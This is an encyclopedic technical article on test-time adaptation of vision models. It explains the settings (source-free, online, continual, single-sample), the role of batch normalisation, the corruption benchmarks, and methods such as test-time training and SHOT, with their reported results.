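# Settings of test-time adaptation: source-free, fully online, continual and single-sample

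## What a test-time adaptation setting specifies

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained machine-learning model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Ordinarily, a model's weights (its numerical parameters) stay fixed after training. This works as long as new inputs resemble the training data, but accuracy falls when they do not. Since about 2020, many papers have studied how much of the lost accuracy a model can recover using only the incoming unlabelled data.

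Driving in bad weather is a standard example. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested a publicly available network that assigns every pixel of a street photograph to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The network had been trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of city streets in good weather, and they ran it on *ACDC* (2021), a set of real driving photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Its score, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, was 69.1 per cent in fog, 59.7 in rain, 57.8 in snow and 40.3 at night. Collecting more driving data may still yield few images of these conditions. Among 10,000 annotated images from BDD100K, a more general driving dataset, the ACDC team found only 1,346 that showed any of the four.

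Suppose a car with such a network drives into fog. A setting specifies whether the clear-weather training images are on board, and whether the software can collect an hour of fog images before it adapts or, as is more likely, must label each frame as it arrives. It also specifies whether the software is told that the fog has begun, and whether it keeps its altered weights or restores the old ones when the fog lifts. A method that works in one setting can be useless, or impossible to run, in another.

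### Kinds of shift and the form of an update

The source data are the labelled pairs of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ that trained the model, drawn from a distribution $p_S(x,y)$. The target data are the unlabelled inputs the model receives at test time, drawn from a distribution $p_T(x,y)$ whose labels are withheld from the model and used only to score the experiment. Since $p(x,y)$ equals both $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, the two distributions can differ in any of these four factors.

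In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same: $p_S(x)\neq p_T(x)$ but $p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x)$. Fog is the usual example, because it changes how a car looks but not its label. In label shift, the class frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: $p_S(y)\neq p_T(y)$ but $p_S(x\mid y)=p_T(x\mid y)$. This happens when a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a region where the disease is common. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists two further kinds. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, as when road-surface features that meant "safe" in dry weather mean "unsafe" in the wet. In conditional shift, the make-up of a class changes, as when the "car" class is mostly sedans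 in training but also includes trucks at test time.

*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, found that most methods address covariate shift. In practice, covariate shift seldom occurs alone. When a car drives from a foggy motorway into a foggier town, it also meets more pedestrians, and an algorithm that has only the images cannot easily separate a change in how things look from a change in which things are there.

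Whatever the shift, most methods change the model by some version of one formula. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the weights at step $t$ and $x_t$ for the input or inputs that arrive then. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(x_t;\theta_t),\qquad \theta_0=\theta_S,$$

where $\theta_S$ are the source weights, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of a loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In ordinary training $L$ compares predictions with labels. Here it has to do without them. It may reward confident predictions, treat the model's own guess as the truth, or score some side task whose answer the input itself contains. The gradient step is not essential either. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write the update more generally as a change to any "writable state",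 which covers averages inside the network, stored examples and even the input, besides the weights.

The formula does not specify whether the prediction for $x_t$ comes before or after the update. Wang and Fink's group predict with $\theta_t$ and then adapt for later inputs. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) defines online adaptation with the update first. Both orders follow the rule that later inputs may not influence earlier predictions, but only updating first lets the model adapt to $x_t$ before predicting on it.

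### The choices that fix a setting

A test-time adaptation setting first specifies access to the source data, because that determines which losses a method can compute. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which defined fully test-time adaptation, compares the alternatives by their losses, with $s$ for source and $t$ for target. Ordinary domain adaptation minimises $L(x^s,y^s)+L(x^s,x^t)$, so it needs both datasets at once. Test-time training adds a self-supervised task to the original training, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and minimises $L(x^s,y^s)+L(x^s)$. At test time, the same task supplies a loss $L(x^t)$. Fully test-time adaptation has only a trained model and $L(x^t)$. Some intermediate methods keep summaries of the source data, such as feature means, after the data are no longer available.

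Source data are often unavailable during adaptation. A company may release a model without them to save bandwidth, protect privacy or guard its investment, and reprocessing a million training images on a small device is impractical anyway. The term "source-free" doesn't fully describe what a method requires. Test-time training, for example, needs no source data after deployment, but it does need control over how the model was trained, which a team using a downloaded network lacks.

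A setting also specifies how much data is available for each update. An algorithm with access to the whole target set can estimate statistics over thousands of inputs and follow stable gradients, but those inputs must be stored. A batch gives a rougher estimate; the Tent experiments used batches of 64 images on ImageNet and 128 on other datasets. With a single input, the algorithm can use only that input and altered copies of it.

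How much test data a method can use before predicting depends on how soon it must predict. Offline adaptation can pass over the target set several times before making final predictions, which suits a laboratory with a month of archived scans. Online adaptation must predict as data arrive, which in benchmarks generally means batch by batch. Waiting for a full batch delays predictions. A camera running at thirty frames a second needs more than two seconds to fill a batch of 64, and the frames it collects will be nearly alike.

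A setting also specifies how the stream of test inputs behaves, which the early papers mostly left implicit. The target condition may stay fixed or change, abruptly or gradually, and earlier conditions may return. Consecutive inputs may be independent or closely related, as in driving footage. Maharana's survey describes the most common protocol for changing conditions as the tidiest one. It presents domains (stretches of data sharing one condition) in a fixed order, with equal lengths and sharp boundaries.

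Finally, a setting specifies when the model is reset to its source weights: after every input, at the start of each new domain, or never. Resetting at each new domain requires a signal that the domain has changed. Experimenters can supply that signal because they assembled the test stream themselves, but it isn't available in a car that drives into fog.

### Evidence and lifetime are separate choices

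Two of these choices, how much evidence informs an update and how long the update lasts, are easy to confuse because the best-known methods tend to pair them in the same ways. Methods that learn from one input usually reset after it, while methods that learn from batches usually carry their weights forward. Niu and colleagues call the range of evidence behind an update its "supervision horizon" and the time its result survives its "persistence horizon", and argue that designers should choose the two separately. The supervision horizon determines how reliable an update is and how long it takes to prepare, while the persistence horizon determines how many predictions a bad update can affect.

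A method can adapt to one input or a batch, and it can then reset its weights or keep the changes. All four combinations exist. MEMO, which compares altered copies of one image, restores the source weights after each input. Yu's benchmark includes a category in which every batch starts from $\theta_0$. Tent in its online form learns from batches and keeps the changes. In the road-scene experiment, Wang and Fink's group set the batch size to one and ran their method, CoTTA, through forty successive stretches of fog, night, rain and snow without ever returning to the full source model. That experiment is both single-sample and continual, and describing its setting requires both terms.

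Although these settings can be combined freely, a method designed for one combination may need redesigning, not just a different reset rule, to work in another. By default, Tent predicts on a batch before computing its gradient step, so the step benefits only the next batch. Restoring the weights after every batch would discard each step before it could help, unless the batch went through the network a second time. Adapting to a single input causes a different problem for a loss that rewards confidence, because the model can minimize the loss by putting all its probability on whichever class it already ranks highest.

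The table gives the five settings in their usual forms.

| Setting | Source access | Evidence per update | Prediction due | Stream | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Source training includes an extra task; no source data needed in use | Usually one input | At once | Any order if reset | Usually reset after each input; online versions keep them |
| Source-free domain adaptation | Source model only | Whole target set, several passes | After adaptation ends | One collected set | Kept for that target set |
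| Fully test-time adaptation | Any finished model | Usually a batch | At once when online | One fixed condition | Kept within the condition, reset before the next |
| Single-sample adaptation | Usually the model only | One input and altered copies | At once | Any order if reset | Usually reset; may be kept |
| Continual adaptation | Any finished model | Usually a batch | At once | Changing, without notice | Kept throughout |

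The rows overlap, because the names arose from different questions. "Source-free" describes access, "single-sample" evidence, and "continual" the stream and the lifetime.

### Batch normalisation

Many of the methods, and many of their failures, pass through one component of the network. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that rescales each feature (one of the many numbers a network computes from an image) to a standard range, in order to speed up training. For a feature value $x$ the layer computes

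$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch. In image networks, it computes them for each feature over all positions in all images in the batch. For use after training, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced these batch values with fixed estimates from the training data, so that the output for an image would not depend on the other images in the batch.

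Those fixed estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ become inaccurate when conditions change. Suppose a feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in clear weather, and fog lowers these to 1 and 0.5. An image patch that scores 1.5 in fog is one standard deviation above the mean, and might have scored 3 in clear weather. Normalizing it with the clear-weather statistics gives −0.5 instead of the +1 that later layers were trained to receive. Taking $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from a batch of foggy images restores the +1 without labels, gradients or changes to the learned weights. Tent also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which are less than 1% of the model's parameters.

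The remedy undoes Ioffe and Szegedy's precaution, because an image's prediction again depends on the other images in its batch. Their explanation of why normalised features keep a stable mean and variance also assumes that the examples in a batch come from the same distribution. If a foggy batch contains only pedestrians, its mean reflects pedestrians as well as fog and the layer subtracts both, so label shift can impair a correction meant for covariate shift.

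### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the evidence in this literature comes from three sets of artificially damaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built them by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the held-out images of existing datasets, each at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
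- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C each start from 10,000 small test images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-C starts from 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and its 15 standard corruptions produce 750,000 images at each severity. Some papers count 19 corruptions because ImageNet-C comes with four extras. The fog is synthetic, and an algorithm draws a different cloud for each image.

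Every corrupted set repeats the same images with the same labels, so class frequencies stay fixed and the benchmarks test something close to pure covariate shift. That description fits less well at the highest severity, level 5. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for a different purpose, excludes severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. When the object is hidden, the image no longer determines the label, so $p(y\mid x)$ has changed too. Adaptation research has nonetheless settled on severity 5, and *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) still used it throughout, citing earlier practice.

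Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how a trained network copes with corruptions it has never seen, and they asked researchers not to train on those corruptions. An adapting model does train on them, though without labels, so its score does not measure the same thing as a fixed network's score. Hendrycks and Dietterich also averaged over all five severities. Such differences in method alone can produce very different figures across papers. The Tent paper, which plots ImageNet-C errors averaged over severities, reports 44.0 per cent error for its method. Wang and Fink's group measured 66.5 per cent for Tent, using severity 5 and sequences of changing corruptions.

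The benchmarks also favour certain methods. Yu and colleagues found that recomputing the batch normalisation statistics, in batches of 64 at severity 5, raised accuracy from 56.5 to 79.0 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, from 53.6 to 63.9 on CIFAR-100-C and from 18.2 to 31.7 on ImageNet-C. It helped much less on datasets with natural shifts, such as the difference between photographs and sketches. On the real fog images in ACDC, it lowered the road-scene network's score from 69.1 to 62.3. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the architecture, a transformer with a single batch normalisation layer. Their use of one image per batch probably also contributed, since the statistics then reflect the particular street as much as the weather.

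### One name for several problems

The terms are used less consistently than the table suggests. *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines test-time adaptation as adapting to a target domain without access to source data, and treats "test-time" and "source-free" domain adaptation as two names for the same problem. The CoTTA paper, also from 2022, notes that some authors use the terms interchangeably, and describes standard test-time adaptation as offline, with the full test set available. In their survey, Xiao and Snoek distinguish source-free domain adaptation, which adds a separate stage between training and use, from test-time adaptation, which happens along with prediction.

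*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) uses "test-time adaptation" as an umbrella term and divides the settings it covers by how test data arrive. Test-time domain adaptation uses all the unlabelled test batches, over several passes, before making final predictions. This is the survey's name for source-free domain adaptation, which had already been called "source data-absent domain adaptation" and "model adaptation". Test-time batch adaptation adapts to each batch separately, so no batch affects the predictions for another. With a batch of one, it becomes single-sample adaptation, or "test-time instance adaptation". Online test-time adaptation processes each batch once and retains what it has learned for later batches.

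The umbrella sense has the advantage of leaving open whether a method may wait for its data. Liang's three classes still combine evidence and lifetime in a single label, and they do not by themselves distinguish models with specially altered training from off-the-shelf ones, or steady targets from changing ones. Later surveys divide the field differently. Xiao and Snoek sort methods by what they adapt (the model, the inference, the normalisation, the sample or the prompt), while Niu's group treat source access, offline or online processing, and single or continual domains as separate dimensions.

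A method's own description can also mislead. Chen and colleagues call the pseudo-labels in their method, AdaContrast, "online" because they refresh them with every batch instead of once per pass over the data. They recommend the method for data streams that cannot be revisited. Yet the memory used to refine those labels is initially filled with randomly selected target images, which a car that has just entered the fog would not have. Yu's benchmark therefore lists AdaContrast under test-time domain adaptation, with the methods that use the whole target set before making predictions.

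## Test-time training and source-free domain adaptation, 2019–2020

Both lines of work began from unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. The network learns the task from the source labels, while a further loss makes the source and target features similar. Some methods match statistics of the features, such as their means. Others train a second classifier to distinguish source features from target features, and train the main network to produce features that the classifier cannot tell apart. To prepare a road-scene network for fog with either approach, an engineer would need the clear-weather training set and fog images before the car went on sale.

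Two papers at the same machine learning conference in 2020 each removed one of these requirements. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for a stock of target images. Its model first learns about fog from the foggy image it has to classify. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) presented SHOT, an algorithm that adapts a trained model using a collected set of unlabelled target images, without the source images. The 2023 survey by Liang and colleagues traces adaptation without source data to work from 2016 that adapted classifiers on top of fixed features.

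### A second task that needs no labels

The extra task in test-time training is to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Researchers had already used this task in classical adaptation. Tejankar and Pirsiavash (2019), in *A simple baseline for domain adaptation using rotation prediction*, trained a network on labelled source images and rotated target images together. Sun's group instead used rotation prediction on the source images during training and then on each test image as it arrived.

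Their network is shaped like a Y. A shared encoder, with weights $\theta_e$, turns the image into features. One branch, with weights $\theta_m$, names the object, and the other, with weights $\theta_s$, predicts the rotation. Source training minimises the sum of the two losses over $n$ labelled images:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_e,\theta_m)+\ell_s(x_i;\theta_e,\theta_s)\Big].$$

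When a test image $x$ arrives, the program makes a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies and adjusts the encoder to reduce the rotation loss $\ell_s(x;\theta_e,\theta_s)$ on them. The unchanged object branch then classifies the image from the adjusted features.

It isn't obvious that an encoder that judges rotation better should also recognise objects better. For a small step of size $\eta$ along the rotation gradient, the change in the object loss is approximately

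$$\ell_m(\theta-\eta\nabla\ell_s)\approx \ell_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell_m,\nabla\ell_s\rangle .$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and the object loss falls. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth convex losses. They also measured the inner product on 75 corrupted test sets (15 corruptions at five severities), because the losses of deep networks are not convex. Its correlation with the improvement in test error was 0.93 when they reset the model after each image and 0.89 when they kept the changes. A deployed system cannot run this check, because computing $\nabla\ell_m$ requires the true label.

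The encoder learns little from some images. In a test on video frames, adaptation raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5 to 21.6 per cent but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2 per cent. Many of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation, and an aeroplane in open sky may look plausible at any angle.

### Resetting after each input, or keeping the weights

The standard version of test-time training takes ten gradient steps on an image, predicts its class, and then resets the encoder to the source weights for the next image. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the result, so the encoder has also been trained on all earlier test images. Both versions update before they predict. Sun and colleagues recommend the online version on the assumption that test inputs come from "the same or smoothly changing distribution shifts".

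The table gives error rates at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions of each benchmark. "Joint training" refers to a network that was trained on both tasks but stays fixed at test time.

| Model | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition only, fixed | 34.6 | 86.6 |
| Joint training, fixed | 33.3 | 85.6 |
| Test-time training, reset after each image | 31.0 | 83.6 |
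| Test-time training, weights kept | 20.4 | 66.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, learning from one image at a time lowers the error of joint training by 2.3 points, while keeping the updated weights from one image to the next lowers it by 12.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from accumulating evidence about a corruption. The experiment favored this accumulation because each run presented a whole test set with a single corruption, in shuffled order, and averaged the score over all of it. On ImageNet-C, accuracy had risen a good deal after 10,000 images and was still rising near the end of the 50,000. The gain would be smaller if the corruption lasted only a few hundred images, as when a car drives out of fog.

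Sun and colleagues also compared the online version with a classical method that had the labelled source data and the entire unlabelled test set from the start, and learned to predict rotation on both. That method averaged 22.6 per cent error on CIFAR-10-C, slightly worse than the online version, which had seen less data at every point. Their explanation is that the classical method must find features that suit both datasets, while the online version can forget the source data. Forgetting did no harm in this experiment because each run stayed with one corruption and never returned to clean images.

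They relaxed the assumption of a fixed condition only slightly, by gradually increasing the strength of three kinds of noise during a test run. The online version still did better than the fixed network. They did not test an abrupt change, such as fog followed by night.

Resetting makes fewer assumptions about the stream. In *MT3*, Bartler, Bühler and colleagues (2021) argue that in practice each input may well have its own corruption, so adapting to one image could make predictions on the next one worse. They kept the reset but changed the source training. Joint training trains the model on both tasks together and relies on their gradients agreeing at test time. During source training, MT3 instead takes a self-supervised step, measures classification accuracy after it, and adjusts the starting weights so that such steps improve accuracy. It also replaces rotation with a task that compares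 two altered views of the same image, since rotation gives little information about an object that looks the same in every orientation.

Test-time training constrains the architecture as well as the source training. Sun's group replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image. With batch normalisation, the resetting version still worked once they restricted updates to images with a high rotation loss, but the online version failed because errors in the one-image statistics built up over thousands of steps. The method is also slow. By their formula, ten steps on batches of 32 copies would take about 640 times as long as an ordinary prediction. MEMO later removed the need for the extra task in source training.

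### SHOT: a frozen classifier and a collected target set

Liang and colleagues designed SHOT for cases in which privacy concerns or limited bandwidth prevent the owner from sharing the source data. For VisDA-C, a benchmark of synthetic and real object images, the compressed source dataset is 7,885 megabytes and the trained network is 173 megabytes.

SHOT (Source Hypothesis Transfer) splits the network into an encoder $g$, which produces features, and a classifier $h$, the last layer, which turns features into probabilities for $K$ classes. It freezes $h$ and adapts a copy of $g$ to the target images. Freezing $h$ is useful because its weights retain some information about the source data. The classifier has one weight vector per class, and source training pulls the features of each class towards the corresponding vector. If the adapted encoder produces features for drawings of mugs that are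 similar to those the source encoder produced for photographs of mugs, the frozen classifier will label the drawings correctly.

Without source features, the algorithm cannot measure directly whether the two sets of features match. Liang's group therefore considered what the outputs would look like if they did. The classifier should be confident about each target image, and the images should not all receive the same label. The information-maximisation loss expresses both conditions. Let $p_i$ be the vector of class probabilities for target image $i$, and let $\hat p$ be the average of these vectors over the target set:

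$$L_{\mathrm{IM}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)-H(\hat p),\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k .$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when all the probability lies on one class and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when every class is equally likely. Minimising the first term makes individual predictions confident. The second, the diversity term, favours an even spread of labels over the set. With 65 classes, a model that confidently labels every image a mug scores $0-0=0$. A model that gives every class equal probability on every image also scores zero, since $\log 65-\log 65=0$. Confident predictions spread evenly over the classes score $-\log 65$, about $-4.17$, which is the minimum.

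This loss can still settle on the wrong class. Suppose an image belongs to the second of five classes and the model gives it probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Greater confidence would probably push it into the first class. SHOT therefore adds pseudo-labels that depend on where the image lies among the other target images. It computes a centre for each class as a weighted average of features, and gives each image the label of the nearest centre:

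$$c_k=\frac{\sum_i p_{ik}\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i p_{ik}},\qquad \hat y_i=\arg\min_k\, d\big(g(x_i),c_k\big),$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $i$ and $d$ is the cosine distance. It then recomputes the centres from these labels and assigns the labels once more. An image whose probabilities slightly favour the wrong class can still lie closer to the centre of the right one.

At the start of each pass through the target set, the full SHOT procedure computes pseudo-labels for every image. It then goes through the set in batches of 64, minimising $L_{\mathrm{IM}}$ plus a weighted cross-entropy on the pseudo-labels. After at most 15 passes, the adapted model makes its final predictions on the same images.

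### Results, and the work done by the diversity term

The main benchmarks contain images of the same classes of object in different styles. Office has 31 classes, with images from a shopping site, a good camera and a webcam. Office-Home has 65 classes in artistic images, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. VisDA-C tests adaptation from 152,000 rendered images to 55,000 real ones in 12 classes, and its score is the average of the accuracies for each class. The last column gives the best result among the earlier methods in the comparison, all of which used source data during adaptation.

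| Accuracy (%) | Source model | Confidence term only | With diversity term | Full SHOT | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 79.3 | 83.5 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Office-Home | 60.2 | 55.5 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 67.6 |
| VisDA-C | 46.6 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 76.4 |

On the two larger benchmarks, SHOT beat the methods that used source data. On handwritten and street-number digits, it raised accuracy from 79.3 to 98.3 per cent, close to the 98.8 per cent of a model trained with target labels. The gains were uneven across classes. On VisDA-C, accuracy on trucks rose from 8.0 to 58.2 per cent, while accuracy on cars fell from 67.6 to 57.3 per cent.

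On Office-Home, SHOT's confidence term alone made the model worse. Adding the diversity term raised accuracy by 15 points, and adding pseudo-labels raised it by another 1.3. Most of SHOT's success on this benchmark therefore depends on the diversity term's assumption about how the target labels are distributed.

### What "source-free" still requires

SHOT uses no source images during adaptation, but it does specify how to train the source model. It softens the source labels by giving a tenth of the weight to a uniform distribution over the classes, fixes the length of the classifier's weight vectors, and places a batch normalisation layer before the classifier. With these measures, the source model reached 60.2 per cent on Office-Home before any adaptation, against 46.1 for the standard network in earlier papers. In tests on one Office-Home task, SHOT's information-maximisation loss worked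 best with all three measures.

The prescribed source training helps, but SHOT can run without it, and in this respect it is less demanding than test-time training. Liang and colleagues also adapted a publicly available ImageNet network, which they had not trained, to photographs containing only some of the ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose from 69.7 to 83.3 per cent, matching a method that used the ImageNet training images. An extended version, *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020), added a rotation task, which the network learns on the target images.

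SHOT also needs the model's weights. Fang, Yap and colleagues (2023), in *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call this the white-box case and distinguish it from the black-box case, in which the owner offers only predictions through an online interface. Their survey also covers methods that make target images resemble source images by using the means and variances stored in batch normalisation layers, which can carry information about the training data even when the data are not released.

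### Why SHOT does not transfer to a stream

The diversity term is lowest when the model predicts every class equally often. The classes in Office-Home and VisDA-C are balanced enough for the term to help, but those in images from a road may not be. Suppose there are only two classes, cars and pedestrians, and 60 of the 64 images in a batch show cars. Confident and entirely correct predictions give an information-maximisation loss of $-0.23$. If the model instead calls 28 of the cars pedestrians, with equal confidence, the labels split evenly and the loss falls to $-0.69$, so minimising the loss favours the wrong predictions.

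With a collected set, SHOT can limit this problem by shuffling, which makes each batch a random sample of the whole set, so an excess of cars in one batch tends to be offset in another. This does not happen in a stream, where neighbouring frames show the same street. Small batches also give a poor estimate of how common each class is. A batch of 64, for example, cannot contain all 65 Office-Home classes. With a single image, $\hat p$ equals $p_1$, so the two terms of the loss cancel and the model learns nothing from them. Liang and colleagues suggest that SHOT's results are weaker on the two small camera sets in Office because it "needs a relatively large target domain".

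Shuffling cannot help when the whole target set is unbalanced. In one experiment, the target images covered only 25 of the 65 Office-Home classes. Liang's group removed the diversity term for this case and discarded class centres with very few images. Accuracy reached 79.3 per cent, against 62.8 for the source model. But the group knew that classes were missing because they had built the test that way, while someone with an unlabelled collection would have to guess. Tejankar and Pirsiavash had noticed a related weakness in the benchmarks of classical adaptation, whose unlabelled target sets contain only the categories that appear in the test. When they removed this restriction, the accuracy of leading methods fell sharply.

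SHOT's pseudo-labels also require a collected set, because the method computes its class centres from the features of every target image. An engineer could apply the same formulas to each arriving batch, but the centres would then describe only the last few seconds of road, and a class absent from the batch would have no reliable centre. A method built for a stream, however, can run over a collected set several times, as the 2023 survey by Liang and colleagues points out.

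### Source-free adaptation in 2025 and 2026

SHOT uses only the source model and the target images, a restriction that recent work has relaxed. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds CLIP, a publicly available model trained to match images with text. Its method, DIFO++, first tunes CLIP's text prompts so that CLIP's predictions share more information with those of the model being adapted. It then trains that model on a mixture of both models' predictions, concentrating on images for which its predictions are still uncertain.

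On Office-Home, DIFO++ reached 84.5 per cent accuracy, against 71.9 for SHOT in the same comparison. Much of the difference comes from CLIP, which scored 76.1 per cent without adaptation or any Office-Home source model. Giving SHOT a CLIP image encoder raised its accuracy to 79.5 per cent. An outside model also makes confidence a better indicator of whether a pseudo-label is correct. On two of the Office-Home tasks, 62.1 per cent of SHOT's pseudo-labels were correct overall and only 64.7 per cent among its most confident predictions, compared with 73.1 and 87.2 per cent for DIFO++. *Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) extends the approach to several large pretrained models.

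The requirements on the target data have changed much less. DIFO++ still makes 15 passes over a collected set, stores predictions for every image in it, and includes a term that pushes the average prediction towards equal class frequencies. Tang and colleagues also took a model trained on Office-Home's artistic images and adapted it to clip art, product pictures and photographs in succession. Its score on the artistic images fell from 92.6 to 77.8 per cent. A hospital that adapts a model to a new scanner in this way should therefore keep the original model for the old scanner.

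Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification*, question the assumption in most of this literature that each image has exactly one label. A street photograph, for example, usually shows cars, people and traffic signs together. Their strict definition of "source-free" rules out stored source features and class statistics, though the source model keeps its batch normalisation averages. They extended SHOT and three other single-label methods to images with several labels and tested them on five tasks. SHOT did better than the unadapted model on three tasks and worse on two. Its mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the images for each class, averaged 51.5 across the tasks, the same as without adaptation. On street scenes with synthetic fog, one of the two tasks where it did worse, it scored 52.7, compared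 with 55.9 without adaptation.

SHOT's nearest-centre rule and diversity term both cause trouble when an image can have several labels. The rule gives each image a single label, so a picture of a car and a pedestrian counts as an example of only one. When each class has its own yes-or-no probability, entropy is highest at an average probability of 0.5, so the diversity term pushes the model to find every class in half of the images. That target is far too high for a class that appears in a few per cent of them.

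Büyükbaş and colleagues' own method, MPACT, builds each class centre only from images in which the model thinks the class is present, and lets one image count towards several centres. It averaged 55.7 and was the only method tested that improved on the source model in all five tasks. It keeps the diversity term, even though its target is wrong, because the combined information-maximisation loss still helped slightly in tests on two of the tasks. MPACT makes 45 passes over the target set. Büyükbaş and colleagues left out CoWA, a method that adapts a multi-label chest X-ray classifier in a single pass over a stream and changes only the classifier's normalisation parameters. They argue that giving CoWA the full target set and repeated passes would turn it into a different method.

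## Fully test-time adaptation on batches, 2020–2021

Test-time training requires control over source training, and SHOT requires a collected set of target images. In 2020, two groups independently showed that a trained network can recover much of the accuracy it loses to image corruptions without meeting either requirement. They kept all learned weights fixed and replaced only the means and variances in the batch normalisation layers with values computed from test images.

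Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argued in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that ImageNet-C scores each image as if the model had never seen the corruption before, whereas a car in a sandstorm or a hospital with a new scanner collects many images with the same defect. They reported mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each of 15 corruptions by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios. A score of 100 matches AlexNet, and lower is better. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on the corrupted images lowered the score of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent. All 25 networks they took from a public library improved, often by about 10 points.

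In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) argued that large services already group incoming inputs into batches of hundreds or thousands, because graphics processors handle them more efficiently that way. A network can therefore compute new statistics in the milliseconds before it predicts. Their ResNet-50 reached a mean corruption error of 60.28.

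The correction has to be applied throughout the network. When Nado and colleagues used batch statistics only in the last normalisation layer, the network did worse than with no correction. Each layer passes its distorted features to the next, and by the last layer the distortion is more than a change in mean and variance.

### How large the batch must be

A mean computed from a few images reflects what those images happen to show as well as the corruption. For independent values with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $n$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so small batches give noisy statistics. Schneider's group reduced the noise by mixing in the source statistics:

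$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2.$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the test batch, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ come from the source data, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ come from the $n$ test images, and the source statistics count as much as $N$ test images. For the feature whose mean is 2 in clear weather and 1 in fog, with $N=16$, the layer uses a mean of about 1.5 when given 16 foggy images and about 1.06 when given 240.

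The table gives the mean corruption error of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Without adaptation it is 76.7.

| Test images in the batch | Source statistics count as 1 image | Source statistics count as 16 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 69.6 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 67.5 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 |
| 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 |

When the source statistics get little weight, adapting on a batch of four images lowers accuracy, and a single image makes ResNet-50 less accurate than AlexNet. With batches of about 32 images or more, the source statistics hardly matter. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also found that 32 images were enough for a large improvement, while Nado and colleagues saw only marginal gains beyond 100 images on CIFAR-10-C.

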